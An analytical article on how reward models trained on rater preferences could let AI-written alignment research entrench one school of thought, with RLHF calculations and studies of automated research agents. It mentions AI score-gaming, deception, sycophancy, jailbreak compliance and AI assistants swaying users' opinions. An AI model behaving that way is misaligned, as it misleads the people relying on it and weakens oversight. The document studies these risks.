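# How AI-produced alignment research could lock in one school of thought by shaping its future raters

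## What the feedback loop is, and why alignment research needs raters

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems behave as people intend, and on finding out whether they do. Until recently people did almost all of it, but AI systems now do some of it, proposing ways to train a model, running the experiments and writing up the results. To get good work from such a system (a research agent), a developer has to give it some signal of what good work is. For much of the field, the only signal available is the opinion of experienced researchers, who disagree with one another.

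Alignment researchers disagree partly by school, a group that shares assumptions about which problems matter and which methods count as progress. Raters are the people or models whose judgments of research quality serve as a training signal. If most of them belong to one school, the research agent will probably produce more work of that school's kind. Newcomers learn the field from that work, reviewers get used to it, and some of them become the next raters. A school that starts with a lead could keep it this way, even if the evidence came to favor another school. This feedback loop is still a hypothesis, though researchers have observed some of its links separately, mostly outside alignment research.

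### The schools and their sizes

Even the scope of the field is defined differently by different groups. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its alignment team works to understand the risks of AI models and keep future ones "helpful, honest, and harmless". Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* includes any technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects. Proving theorems about idealized agents fits the second description easily and the first less easily.

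Arb sorts the field into roughly 70 research agendas. An agenda may be united by similar methods or aims or, in Arb's words, "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Several agendas can belong to one school, and four schools cover much of the range.

In iterative alignment, the teams that finish commercial models train a model, look at what it does, adjust it, and repeat. Arb lists the assumptions behind this approach with some irony, including that language models don't seem very dangerous, that progress is generally smooth, and that a model will not begin to deceive people without warning. In a typical study, Alex Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models to answer a question the same way whether or not the prompt also invited flattery or contained a jailbreak.

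Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a model's internal components compute, hoping to predict behavior that no test has yet brought out. For example, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the circuits a model uses when it reasons backward to a false answer, then altered the internal features involved to check their account of the causal structure.

Researchers who work on debate want two AI systems to argue a question in front of a judge who could not answer it alone. They bet that, in the long run, it is easier to argue convincingly for something true than for something false. Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving have proposed a version in which one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true.

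Agent foundations is the most mathematical of the four. Its researchers study what an agent is and what it would mean for one to be aligned, regardless of the hardware or training method that produced it. For example, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter formalized how a well-known ideal agent goes wrong once it is part of the world it reasons about.

The table groups some of Arb's agendas under these schools. The grouping is loose, especially in the theoretical rows.

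| School | Agenda in Arb's review | Estimated full-time staff | Works listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Iterative alignment | more than 500 | 18 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Reverse engineering | 100–200 | 33 |
| | Sparse coding (splitting a model's activity into readable features) | 50–100 | 44 |
| Debate | Debate | no estimate | 6 |
| | Asymptotic guarantees (proofs that a safety process works in the limit) | 5–10 | 4 |
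| Agent foundations | Agent foundations | no estimate | 10 |
| | Natural abstractions (which concepts different minds would share) | 1–10 | 10 |
| | Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of intelligent agents) | 3 | 6 |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and let the same people and papers appear under several agendas. The review covers the year to 30 November 2025, in a field that Arb thought was growing by about 20% a year. It mostly captures work that is easy to write up as a paper, so it may undercount the theorists.

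Still, the gap in staff is hard to explain away. Iterative alignment has more than 500 people, and the two agent-foundations agendas with an estimate have at most 13, a ratio of close to forty to one. The ratio of listed works is 18 to 16, though the lists are hand-picked and do not measure volume. This difference matters for choosing raters, because a panel selected in proportion to staff would include almost no theorists, while a panel of people with work on Arb's lists would include quite a few.

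### Why people have to judge much of this work

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how an evaluator can tell whether it is good. Evaluation is very important for automation because developers can train an AI directly on the evaluator's verdicts, and even if they don't, they need those verdicts to know whether the AI is improving.

Much alignment research is empirical, and Carlsmith thinks people can judge it about as well as they judge biology or physics. One of his examples is the finding by Jan Betley and colleagues that a language model trained on insecure code becomes misaligned in ways that have nothing to do with code. A skeptic can rerun that experiment, change the training data, or derive a new prediction from the proposed explanation and test it. Someone still has to judge whether the experiment was worth doing and what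 the result means, but later results can contradict a wrong judgment.

Conceptual research lacks that protection. Carlsmith defines it as research that neither experiments nor formal proof can do much to settle at the time someone has to evaluate it. People can think and argue about it, but no answer arrives to show who was right. He includes philosophy, futurism, and the parts of alignment research that describe threats in advance, clarify notions such as agency, or assemble an overall case that a system is safe. One of his examples is a 2019 paper on learned optimization by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which analyzed how training might produce a model with goals of its own, years before anyone could test much of the idea. The definition does not depend on how abstract the work is. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith excludes it because physicists could check it with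 predictions and mathematics. The category also changes over time, because stronger models have made some older speculation testable.

Carlsmith considers the human record of judging conceptual work weak, and points to disagreements that persist for decades. But he concedes that analytic philosophers who reject each other's conclusions often agree about which papers are good. If alignment researchers did too, raters from rival schools would give similar scores and the makeup of the panel would hardly matter. Carlsmith's observations suggest that they agree less. He reports that researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is good, and that he has met people who think conceptual work is basically the only kind that counts and others who think it basically irrelevant. He also asks "according to who?" when a developer promises research at the level of top human experts.

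Some research is outcome-gradable, meaning that its success can be scored by a measurement fixed in advance, without a rater's opinion. Carlsmith calls such domains "number go up". Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a clear case. The task was to train a strong model using only the guidance of a weaker one, and the score was the share of the performance gap between the two that the training recovered. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude then reached 0.97 after five more days.

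*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, extended this approach to ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents tested training methods on several public benchmarks at once. To check whether the gains carried over, Chen and colleagues used a benchmark the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on it for all ten faults. They also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven, but the comparison favors the agents because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

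Such a setup still depends on taste, because people choose the benchmarks. In some of them a language model grades the answers, so the score reflects somebody's notion of what deception looks like. The measurement can also miss what matters. When Anthropic applied the agents' best method to a production model, it found no statistically significant improvement. The company had picked the problem because it suited automation unusually well, and says most alignment problems are not nearly as neat. Elsewhere, Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

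A developer therefore cannot stay neutral between schools by dropping raters and training on benchmarks alone. Iterative alignment has many metrics to improve, but agent foundations has almost none, so a research agent trained only on scores would learn little about how to do it. If the developer does use raters, what the agent learns about agent foundations depends on who they are.

### The loop in four steps

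Expert judgment is slow and expensive, and training a research agent takes far more verdicts than a few dozen specialists can give. Developers get around such shortages with a reward model: a model trained to predict raters' judgments, whose scores then serve to train another model. In the usual design a rater reads two pieces of work, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each piece a score, *r*, and training adjusts its scores until they fit the raters' choices through a formula such as

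P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If A and B have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one, and if A leads by 2 points, a rater will prefer A about 88% of the time. After training on enough comparisons, the reward model can score work that no rater has read.

The score then guides reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. In each of many rounds, the research agent produces many attempts at a task, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure changes the agent to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The agent receives only the scores, which estimate what the raters would have preferred, without any reasons.

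The loop as a whole runs as follows.

1. Ratings by researchers train a reward model.
2. The reward model shapes the research that agents produce.
3. That research shapes people: the newcomers who learn from it and the reviewers who use it as background.
4. Those people, together with the papers and reviews now in circulation, supply the ratings and training data for the next reward model.

A reward model can learn to undervalue a kind of research even when its raters are honest and know their own areas well. Suppose three agent-foundations researchers prove that a certain class of agents, if they can rewrite themselves, will not reliably keep an off switch working. The proof is correct, and the paper includes no experiment. A developer is training a reward model on ratings from a hundred alignment researchers, of whom five work on theory. The raters compare the paper with a tidy study of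 how often current models obey a shutdown command. Most prefer the study because they can't see how they would use the theorem. From this and similar comparisons, the reward model learns to give low scores to proofs without experiments.

The developer then trains a research agent on those scores and sets it to work on shutdown. Early in training, some of its proposals extend the theorem, but these score poorly and become rare. A year later the agent has written four hundred papers, nearly all of which measure how often models comply.

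A doctoral student now enters the field and asks the agent for an introduction. She reads thirty of those papers and learns to think of shutdown as a compliance rate. When one of the three theorists submits a sequel, she reviews it and judges it competent but off topic. Two years later the developer invites her onto its new panel. The original paper comes up again, now with few citations and no follow-up work, and it does worse than before, although nobody has found a mistake in the proof. Meanwhile, the reviews and the four hundred papers have gone into the training data of the next models.

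No AI in this scenario has bad intentions either. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automated research could convince people that a badly misaligned system is safe even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. They are concerned with errors that human judges fail to catch, but the loop could do harm even if every paper were sound, because other papers would never be written.

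### Lock-in and justified convergence

Settling on one approach can be good for a field. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean an achievement that a scientific community accepts for a time as a model for its problems and solutions. Rival schools argue over fundamentals until a field has a paradigm. Researchers can then take the fundamentals for granted and work on details, which Kuhn thought gave mature science much of its power. Many alignment researchers call their field pre-paradigmatic and would like that to change.

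How the agreement comes about matters. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how a market can settle on one technology for poor reasons. In his model, two technologies compete, and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it, which he called increasing returns. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer one technology and half the other, and at first they buy the one they prefer. Eventually, chance gives one technology a big enough lead that even buyers who naturally prefer the other find it more useful, and from then on everyone buys it. The winner may be the technology that would have served people worse in the long run.

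A school of research is locked in when it stays dominant because it was dominant before, even if evidence favors a rival. Ratings, training texts and newly trained researchers would play the role of Arthur's earlier buyers. Convergence on one school is justified when it follows from evidence that rival schools can check. Lock-in and justified convergence can look identical from outside, since in both cases one school has most of the papers and researchers.

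Sparse coding shows how hard it can be to tell them apart. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team that had worked on the method's main tool, the sparse autoencoder, published negative results on practical tasks and said it would give such research lower priority. Other researchers could test those results, so a general move away from the tool would have been a fair example of justified convergence. Yet Arb Research lists 44 works on sparse coding for that year, more than for any other interpretability agenda. Some of that work was presumably already under way, some researchers had answers to the criticism, and others may have continued because they already had the tools and collaborators. We can't determine from the number of papers how much each of these reasons contributed.

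### Which links researchers have observed

Training a reward model on human ratings is routine for chat assistants, but neither of the agent experiments described above did this with expert ratings of alignment research. Both used benchmark scores instead. The closest either came to using a rater was a side experiment by Chen and colleagues, who let agents proceed only with methods that a language model judged novel enough. The novelty score of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The research moved toward what the judge favored, even though the judge only filtered proposals and did not train the agents. Anthropic also found that its agents quickly settled on similar ideas when they did not get different starting points, so some narrowing can occur without a rater.

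Most of the evidence about AI-written work's influence on people, and about its return as training data, comes from outside alignment research. A survey of AI in scholarly publishing found that nobody had traced the corresponding loop in that field from end to end. No known study has traced the effect of one panel's ratings through a research agent to the next panel's judgments.

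## How a reward model turns a majority taste into research output

In the first two steps of the loop, ratings train a reward model and the reward model shapes what a research agent writes. No known study has run both steps with a panel of alignment researchers and counted the agent's output by school. But the standard training method has a simple mathematical form, so with a few assumptions we can calculate how strongly the raters' majority preference carries over into the output.

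### One round with a 60/40 panel

Suppose 100 raters, 60 from school A and 40 from school B, compare pairs of equally good research proposals, one from each school. Every rater picks the proposal from their own school, so A's proposals win 60% of the comparisons.

The developer pools these votes and fits a reward model to them with the formula given earlier, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model gives each proposal a single score, whoever the reader is. It has no way to represent sixty people who like a kind of work and forty who don't, only a kind of work that wins 60% of the time. The fit is best when the predicted chance of a win for A equals the observed one:

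1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)) = 0.6.

Solving for the gap between the two scores gives

*r*_A − *r*_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

The fraction 0.6/0.4 is the odds of the rater split, so the reward gap is the logarithm of those odds. An evenly split panel would produce a gap of zero.

Next, the developer trains the research agent on the scores. If training only maximized the average score, the agent would end up writing only school A proposals, because they always score slightly higher. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with an even narrower split. When 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, a model trained purely to maximize reward always gives the first.

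Developers usually hold training back with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a strength, *b*, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. Suppose the starting model writes half its proposals in each school's style, and let *s* be A's share after training. Training then looks for the *s* that maximizes

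*s*·*r*_A + (1 − *s*)·*r*_B − *b*·[*s* ln(*s*/0.5) + (1 − *s*) ln((1 − *s*)/0.5)].

The first two terms are the average reward. The bracket is the KL divergence, which is zero at *s* = 0.5 and grows as the share moves in either direction. At the maximum, a tiny change in *s* gains as much reward as it costs in penalty, so the derivative is zero:

*r*_A − *r*_B = *b* · ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)).

The left side is ln 1.5. Dividing by *b* and removing the logarithm leaves

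*s* / (1 − *s*) = 1.5^(1/*b*).

Training raises the odds of the rater split to the power 1/*b*, the round's amplification exponent. When this exponent is above 1, the majority's lead grows. The table shows A's share of the output for several panels.

| Raters preferring A | *b* = 2 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 2/3 | *b* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50.5% | 51% | 51.5% | 55.0% |
| 60% | 55.1% | 60% | 64.8% | 88.4% |
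| 75% | 63.4% | 75% | 83.9% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 96.4% | over 99.9% |

At *b* = 1, each school's share of the output equals its share of the raters. A stronger penalty makes the output more even than the panel, and a weaker one makes it less even. At *b* = 0.2, a school with 40% of the raters gets less than 12% of the output, although its proposals were as good as the others'. If that output influenced the next panel, the next round would start from a larger majority.

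The reward gap also handicaps B's proposals when proposals differ in quality. Suppose a proposal's score is the sum of a quality term and a school term. A proposal from B then needs 0.405 more points of quality than one from A to get the same score. With an evenly split panel, that much extra quality would win 60% of comparisons. If the panel were 90/10, B's proposal would need enough extra quality to tie with A's that it would win 90% of comparisons with an evenly split panel.

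The reward model learns the same gap whatever reasons the raters had for their votes. If A's majority came from experiments that B's members could check and had failed to answer, the output would shift by the same amount, but that shift would be justified convergence. A developer can't tell from the votes alone whether the majority reflects such evidence or only taste.

### Preference collapse

The two-school result is a special case of a general one, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves in a few lines. After training with a KL penalty, the probability of each text is its probability under the starting model, multiplied by e^(*r*/*b*) and rescaled so that everything adds up to one. For two schools and any starting model, this becomes

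output odds = starting odds × (rater odds)^(1/*b*).

Xiao and colleagues use the same general result to show that the output matches the raters' split only if *b* is 1 and the starting model is balanced. They call it preference collapse when training almost eliminates a minority's preferences. Under the formula, this can happen in two ways.

One is a weak KL penalty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, covers the limiting case in which the penalty disappears and the model puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward this kind of collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward. It argues that the KL penalty only counteracts that pressure, and that a developer has to tune the penalty carefully to keep the output from degenerating. It instead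 proposes dividing each outcome's reward by how often the model already produces it, so that common outcomes earn less.

The other way is a lopsided starting model. If 99% of its proposals follow A, an evenly split panel leaves A's share at 99%, and a 60/40 majority for B lowers it only to 98.5% at *b* = 1. To see how lopsided real models are, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small language models and compared the probabilities the models gave to the two answers in each pair. Very often one answer had nearly all the probability. The reward model's preferences over the same pairs were far more even.

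They suspect that length explains much of this. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a longer answer is usually far less probable than a shorter one. This makes the finding less alarming for schools of research, because a school's share of the output is the sum of the probabilities of a huge number of possible texts, long and short. That share can be balanced even if almost every pair of texts is not.

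As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards varied output and, in theory, makes it match the reward model's preferences exactly. The pure version did not produce natural language, so they applied the new term only to texts to which the starting model gave a reasonably high probability. At *b* = 1, this reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% on one model and 41% on the other. On the larger model, the best setting also more than doubled the length of the answers, and the text scored somewhat worse on a standard measure of predictability. If the remedy worked perfectly, a panel split 60/40 would lead to output split 60/40. Training would no longer enlarge the majority, but the remedy would not correct an unrepresentative panel.

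Penalties are usually weak in practice. In work on mathematical reasoning, *PrAg-PO* (2026) describes a *b* of 0.04 as "substantially larger" than usual. That setting delayed the collapse of training but lowered accuracy, because it kept the model too close to where it started. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on stabilizing reinforcement learning, calls a *b* of 1 extreme. In the two-school calculation, *b* = 0.04 would raise the odds to the 25th power. A's share of the output would then be more than 99.9% with a 60/40 panel, and 73% even with a 51/49 panel.

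These numbers don't carry over directly to the reasoning tasks. A penalty's strength matters only relative to the size of the rewards, and those tasks use a different scale from the log odds above. If a developer multiplied every reward by ten and left *b* alone, the exponent would also be ten times as large. The incentive does carry over, because developers choose *b* to get high scores and stable training and have no particular reason to choose a value that preserves the raters' split.

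The usual penalty also protects small schools poorly. *ARMOR* explains that it applies when the trained model produces texts the starting model would rarely have written, but not when the trained model stops producing texts the starting model would have written. Suppose a school accounts for 10% of the starting model's output and training eliminates it. The KL divergence is then ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105, so the penalty at *b* = 0.2 is only 0.021 reward points. With the reward gap of 0.405, replacing that 10% with the favored school's work gains about 0.041 points, so dropping the school increases the net reward.

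The formula's exact optimum leaves the small school slightly better off, with 1.4% of the output. But real training learns from samples, and if it draws eight attempts per prompt, about 89% of those groups will contain nothing from the small school. The school's work can't earn a reward in those groups, however good it might have been.

### Where the calculation breaks down

Actual raters are less partisan than the ones in the example. If members of both schools prefer their own side's proposal only 80% of the time, a panel that is 60% A gives A 56% of the votes. A's share of the output at *b* = 0.2 then falls from 88% to 77%. The gap could shrink to almost nothing if researchers who disagree about conclusions still agreed about which papers are good, as Carlsmith says analytic philosophers often do.

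The prompt matters at least as much. The formula applies to each prompt separately, and schools compete only where a prompt leaves the choice of approach open. A researcher who asks for a proof about idealized agents will probably still get one, because an experiment on current models would be a poor answer to that request. A newcomer who asks what to study about shutdown leaves the choice to the model, so the raters' majority has its full effect. It has the same effect on every project that an agent picks for itself, so it influences more of the research as developers give agents more independence.

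Proposals within a school also vary in quality, and this can help a minority. A weak penalty concentrates the output on the highest-scoring proposals, whichever school they come from. If B produces many mediocre proposals and a few exceptional ones, its share at a low *b* could be larger than the table suggests. But raters from A would have to recognize B's exceptional proposals, and they may not in a field that disagrees about what counts as progress.

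Developers often stop training before the model reaches the optimum, which keeps its output closer to the starting model's. A popular training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) can have the opposite effect because it rescales rewards. It compares several attempts at the same prompt, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. If a group has four proposals from school A and four from school B, and the rewards differ only by school, A's proposals get +1 and B's get −1 after rescaling, whether the original gap was 0.405 (from a 60/40 panel) or 0.04 (from a 51/49 panel). Differences in quality would weaken this effect by adding to the standard deviation, but on prompts where all attempts are about equally good, a slight majority can have nearly as much influence as a large one.

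The calculation is therefore most useful for identifying which factors matter: how partisan the raters are, how open the prompts are, how balanced the starting model is, and how large the penalty is relative to the rewards. The 88.4% figure comes from one plausible combination of these factors.

### Training an AI on one expert's taste

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on judgments of alignment research. For each research proposal, the model had to write a plan of about 1,000 words for the best first experiment that a full-time researcher could finish in about a week. Ye and Benton collected the proposals from two fellowship programs, ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS) and the Anthropic Fellows Program, and used about 300 for training and 60 for testing.

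A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded all the plans in place of a human expert. Its instructions were to draw on "general research taste and expertise in empirical alignment research", write a detailed critique, and then give a score from 0 to 100. A score of 50 meant a plan that a median alignment researcher might write, and 100 meant the work of a world-class one.

Training directly on these scores raised the average by 18 points, using on the order of 100,000 graded plans. With further training, the model's outputs lost their variety, a failure called mode collapse. Ye and Benton stopped the runs by hand, based on how far the collapse had gone, and treated the score at that point as the best achievable. The settings listed for these runs do not give the strength of any KL penalty. In a parallel experiment, they trained another small model to write short stories and used no KL penalty.

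The researchers mainly wanted to get the same gain from fewer expert verdicts. They let Haiku 4.5 grade the plans itself, trained against those grades, and periodically updated the grader with new critiques from the stronger model. An untrained Haiku grader recovered 39% of the 18-point gain before the expert's scores began to fall. A grader trained to reproduce the expert's full critiques recovered all of it with a tenth as many expert verdicts. In the story experiment, a grader that learned only the numerical scores failed much sooner than one that learned from the critiques.

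This efficiency would make expert ratings practical for alignment research, and Ye and Benton have in mind cases where only a small group of people can judge well enough. But a small panel can easily be lopsided by chance. Suppose a developer picks ten raters at random from a large field with two equally big schools. One school or the other will get at least six seats about 75% of the time. So the 60/40 panel in the calculation above could arise without any bias in recruitment.

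Ye and Benton did not measure diversity across schools, and their setup would have allowed little of it. All the proposals were empirical, and the instructions demanded exact models, data sources and evaluation metrics, which are of little use to a theorist. Each proposal also fixed the research direction before the model began to write. There was only one rater, so there was no minority of raters to outvote. The collapsed plans may have shared one school's assumptions about what makes a good experiment, or only a template that the grader scored highly.

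The experiment shows that a model can learn to satisfy a rater's taste in alignment research, and that its output soon becomes less varied as it does. Ye and Benton note that using a language model as the rater simplifies actual expert preferences, and they ran each method only once or twice. The rater's own taste also came from earlier training on human writing and human ratings, so this experiment was not the beginning of a loop.

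### Citations as a reward

Expert panels are expensive, but the scientific literature already contains millions of judgments in the form of citations. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used these citations to train a judge, then used the judge to train a model that proposes research ideas.

They formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published through 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and about the same time, but one had significantly more citations. The judge read both titles and abstracts and predicted which paper was cited more. Training raised the best judge's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4 Thinking's 81.6%. It did about as well on papers from 2025, which came out after the training period. The judge also got better at predicting review scores. On pairs of submissions to a large machine-learning conference,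 it picked the one with the higher scores 88.5% of the time, up from 76.8% before training.

To train the idea model, Tong and colleagues gave it a highly cited paper from 2025 and had it propose several follow-up ideas. A smaller version of the judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was its share of wins. After training, a panel of three language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained model's for 81.5% of the test papers. Much of this improvement did not depend on citations, since an idea model trained with an ordinary language model as its judge reached 73.0%. The difference was wider on papers from later in the year, at 83.0% against 70.5%.

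With this design, past popularity enters the reward directly. A larger school has more people to cite its papers, so its papers will tend to have more citations at equal quality. Tong and colleagues guard against the corresponding problem between fields by comparing papers only within a field. They also confirmed that the judge's improvement held on pairs with similar topics and on pairs linked to the same faculty member. But they say their field categories are still coarse. Two schools of alignment research could easily fall into the same category, and a judge that learned to favor the larger school would then look accurate.

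The published formulas also imply that the judge can turn a modest majority into a unanimous one. In training, the judge got a reward of 1 for naming the more cited paper and 0 for naming the other. Suppose that when a paper from school A is paired with one from school B, the A paper is more cited 60% of the time, and that nothing in the abstracts shows which pairs are the exceptions. The judge then earns the most reward by choosing A every time. The idea model receives these verdicts only as wins and losses, with no information about how close each decision was, so a 60/40 tendency in the citation record could become 100/0 in the reward even before the penalty applies. Tong and colleagues did not test for this. Their judge does detect real differences between papers, so the effect should be largest where the abstracts reveal little besides the school.

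*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) describes another such system, which uses reinforcement learning on a learned reward for impact. When language-model evaluators compared ideas with references from past research, they judged this system's ideas impactful more often than those of a model that had only imitated examples.

Neither result shows that the ideas were good, because Tong and colleagues did not carry any of them out. They list recognizing distinctive and diverse ideas as future work. They also note that some papers attract few citations at first and become very influential later. An approach like that would score poorly under this reward in its early years, when it most needed people to work on it.

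### Research agents narrow their ideas without raters too

Research agents can converge even when no rater is involved, as they did in Anthropic's two studies of outcome-gradable alignment research, so sameness in their output isn't necessarily due to raters.

In the earlier one, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), nine copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model with a weak one's guidance. Wen, Qiu and colleagues compared giving each agent its own broad research direction, from which it developed concrete ideas, with giving the agents no direction. In both setups, the agents could read one another's findings in a shared forum. To measure variety, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven method families, such as self-training, ensembles and data filtering. They computed the Shannon entropy of the mix, which is zero when all agents use one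 family and about 3.5 bits when all eleven are equally common.

Without directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few families of methods, especially self-training. Assigning directions kept them spread out, and they made faster progress and finished with a higher score. Vague directions worked best. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool leaned heavily toward self-training, and the agents did much worse. More rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

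Results were more mixed in the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, which covered ten alignment faults. On average across the ten runs, the variety of ideas stayed roughly flat, with a slight decline, and it did not predict how well the agents did. However, the agents had reached about 80% of their final score after the first quarter of a run. They kept exploring to the end on privacy violations, hallucination and reward hacking, but most of the other runs settled on a single mechanism partway through.

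When the agents settled on a method, they usually chose one the published literature already favored. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to "the dominant literature", which the agents encountered in their original training and in a survey of prior work that other agents compiled at the start of each run. In a test with one run per condition, leaving out that survey lowered the final score from 29.4% to 20.7%, so a developer has good reason to keep it.

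On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, though, the agents switched from the training method favored in the literature to a different one about halfway through, once it scored better. Research that can be graded by outcomes has an advantage here over research that depends on raters, because a neglected method can win as soon as someone tries it and measures the result.

Assigning different starting points was also less effective in August than in April. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different ideas from human researchers and compared them with teams that shared one human idea or had none. The varied teams began with an entropy of 1.9 bits, against 1.5 for teams with a shared idea, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to about 1.3 equally common families out of eight.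 The August agents had explicit permission to abandon their starting idea if something else clearly worked better, which may explain part of the difference from April.

A filter on proposals had a more lasting effect. In the novelty experiment mentioned earlier, a judge with web access rejected any method that did not score above 60 out of 100 for surprise. Agents could revise and resubmit rejected methods without limit. The winning methods became much more novel than the best human ideas, which scored 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, and they matched or beat the unfiltered runs on the benchmarks. In separate conversations designed to provoke each fault, the novel method was far safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The filter moved agents away from their default approaches but did not identify which alternatives were good.

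Two studies from outside alignment suggest that this tendency is general. In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents edit the code of four language-model projects for 500 rounds and kept only the edits that improved a score. The number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50–70%, though a simple comparison of the edits did not show this loss of variety because the agents kept changing different lines of code. By round 300, gains on the score were 2.0 to 2.6 times the gains on independent tests. The researchers attribute the narrowing to the model's initial preference for certain kinds of edit, such as changes to the learning rate, which grew stronger because only successful edits were kept.

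In that experiment, as in Anthropic's, the agents' own weights did not change. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) did change a model's weights, using reinforcement learning to train it on the measured results of its ideas. The average idea improved, but the best one, which is what matters for scientific discovery, did not, because the model converged on a few simple ideas that were easy to carry out. When the team instead used the results to guide a search, with no retraining, a Claude model found a method that raised accuracy on a mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%.

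In all of these experiments, the reward or selection came from measured outcomes, so the narrowing resulted from the models, the literature they had absorbed and the pressure to raise a score. It also happened at a finer level than the loop requires. Self-training and ensembles are rival techniques within one school of alignment research, and a team could use all eleven method families without leaving that school.

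Still, a model's existing habits would set the odds that its raters then shift. Suppose that an agent, before any training on ratings, writes 90% of its open-ended proposals in A's style because most of the papers it has read are in that style. An evenly split panel would leave that share at 90%. A panel with a 60/40 majority for B would lower it to 86% at *b* = 1 and to 54% at *b* = 0.2. Here a weak penalty helps B, the minority school in the literature, because it lets the raters override what the agent has read. In the first two cases, someone who saw only the finished output might blame the raters for a preference that predated their ratings. A developer could separate the two influences by counting the agent's proposals by school before and after training, which none of these studies did.

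## How AI-written research shapes new researchers and human reviewers

In the third step of the loop, a research agent's output changes the people who will later judge research. Papers are only one influence on a newcomer. Before anyone asks her to rate other people's research, an AI assistant may suggest what to work on, a fellowship offers her certain projects, and people who like that kind of work fund or hire her.

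No known study has followed alignment trainees to see whether AI-written research changes which school of thought they join. The available evidence consists of short experiments, mostly on people who aren't researchers, and a fair amount of information about who trains, funds and hires whom in the field.

### Opinions shift toward the assistant's

Writing with an AI assistant can change what people believe as well as what they write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant shifted both the opinions expressed in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the writers' answers in an attitude survey afterward. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal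 Issues* describes two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in which biased autocomplete suggestions had a similar effect, on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Mor Naaman, who also worked on the 2023 experiment, told Science News that few people realize chatbots are pushing them to think a certain way.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. A writer notices a suggestion, rewrites it in her own tone, adds her own experience, and takes its framing into her reasoning. The suggestion also affects which ideas feel natural to pursue next. The study was not strictly causal, and its implications are strongest for assistants that offer opinions. If the explanation is right, an assistant could sway a student toward a school of thought without arguing for it, just by suggesting that school's terms and methods often enough.

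People also defer to AI when they make judgments. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. They changed their answer 32.7% of the time when the algorithm disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. A rater who sees a model's verdict on a paper before giving her own is in a similar position.

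These experiments measured effects during or soon after a single session, on questions in which most participants had no professional stake. Researchers who have defended a position for ten years would probably change their views less. The results are more relevant to newcomers, who may not have a position yet.

### Better ideas, less variety

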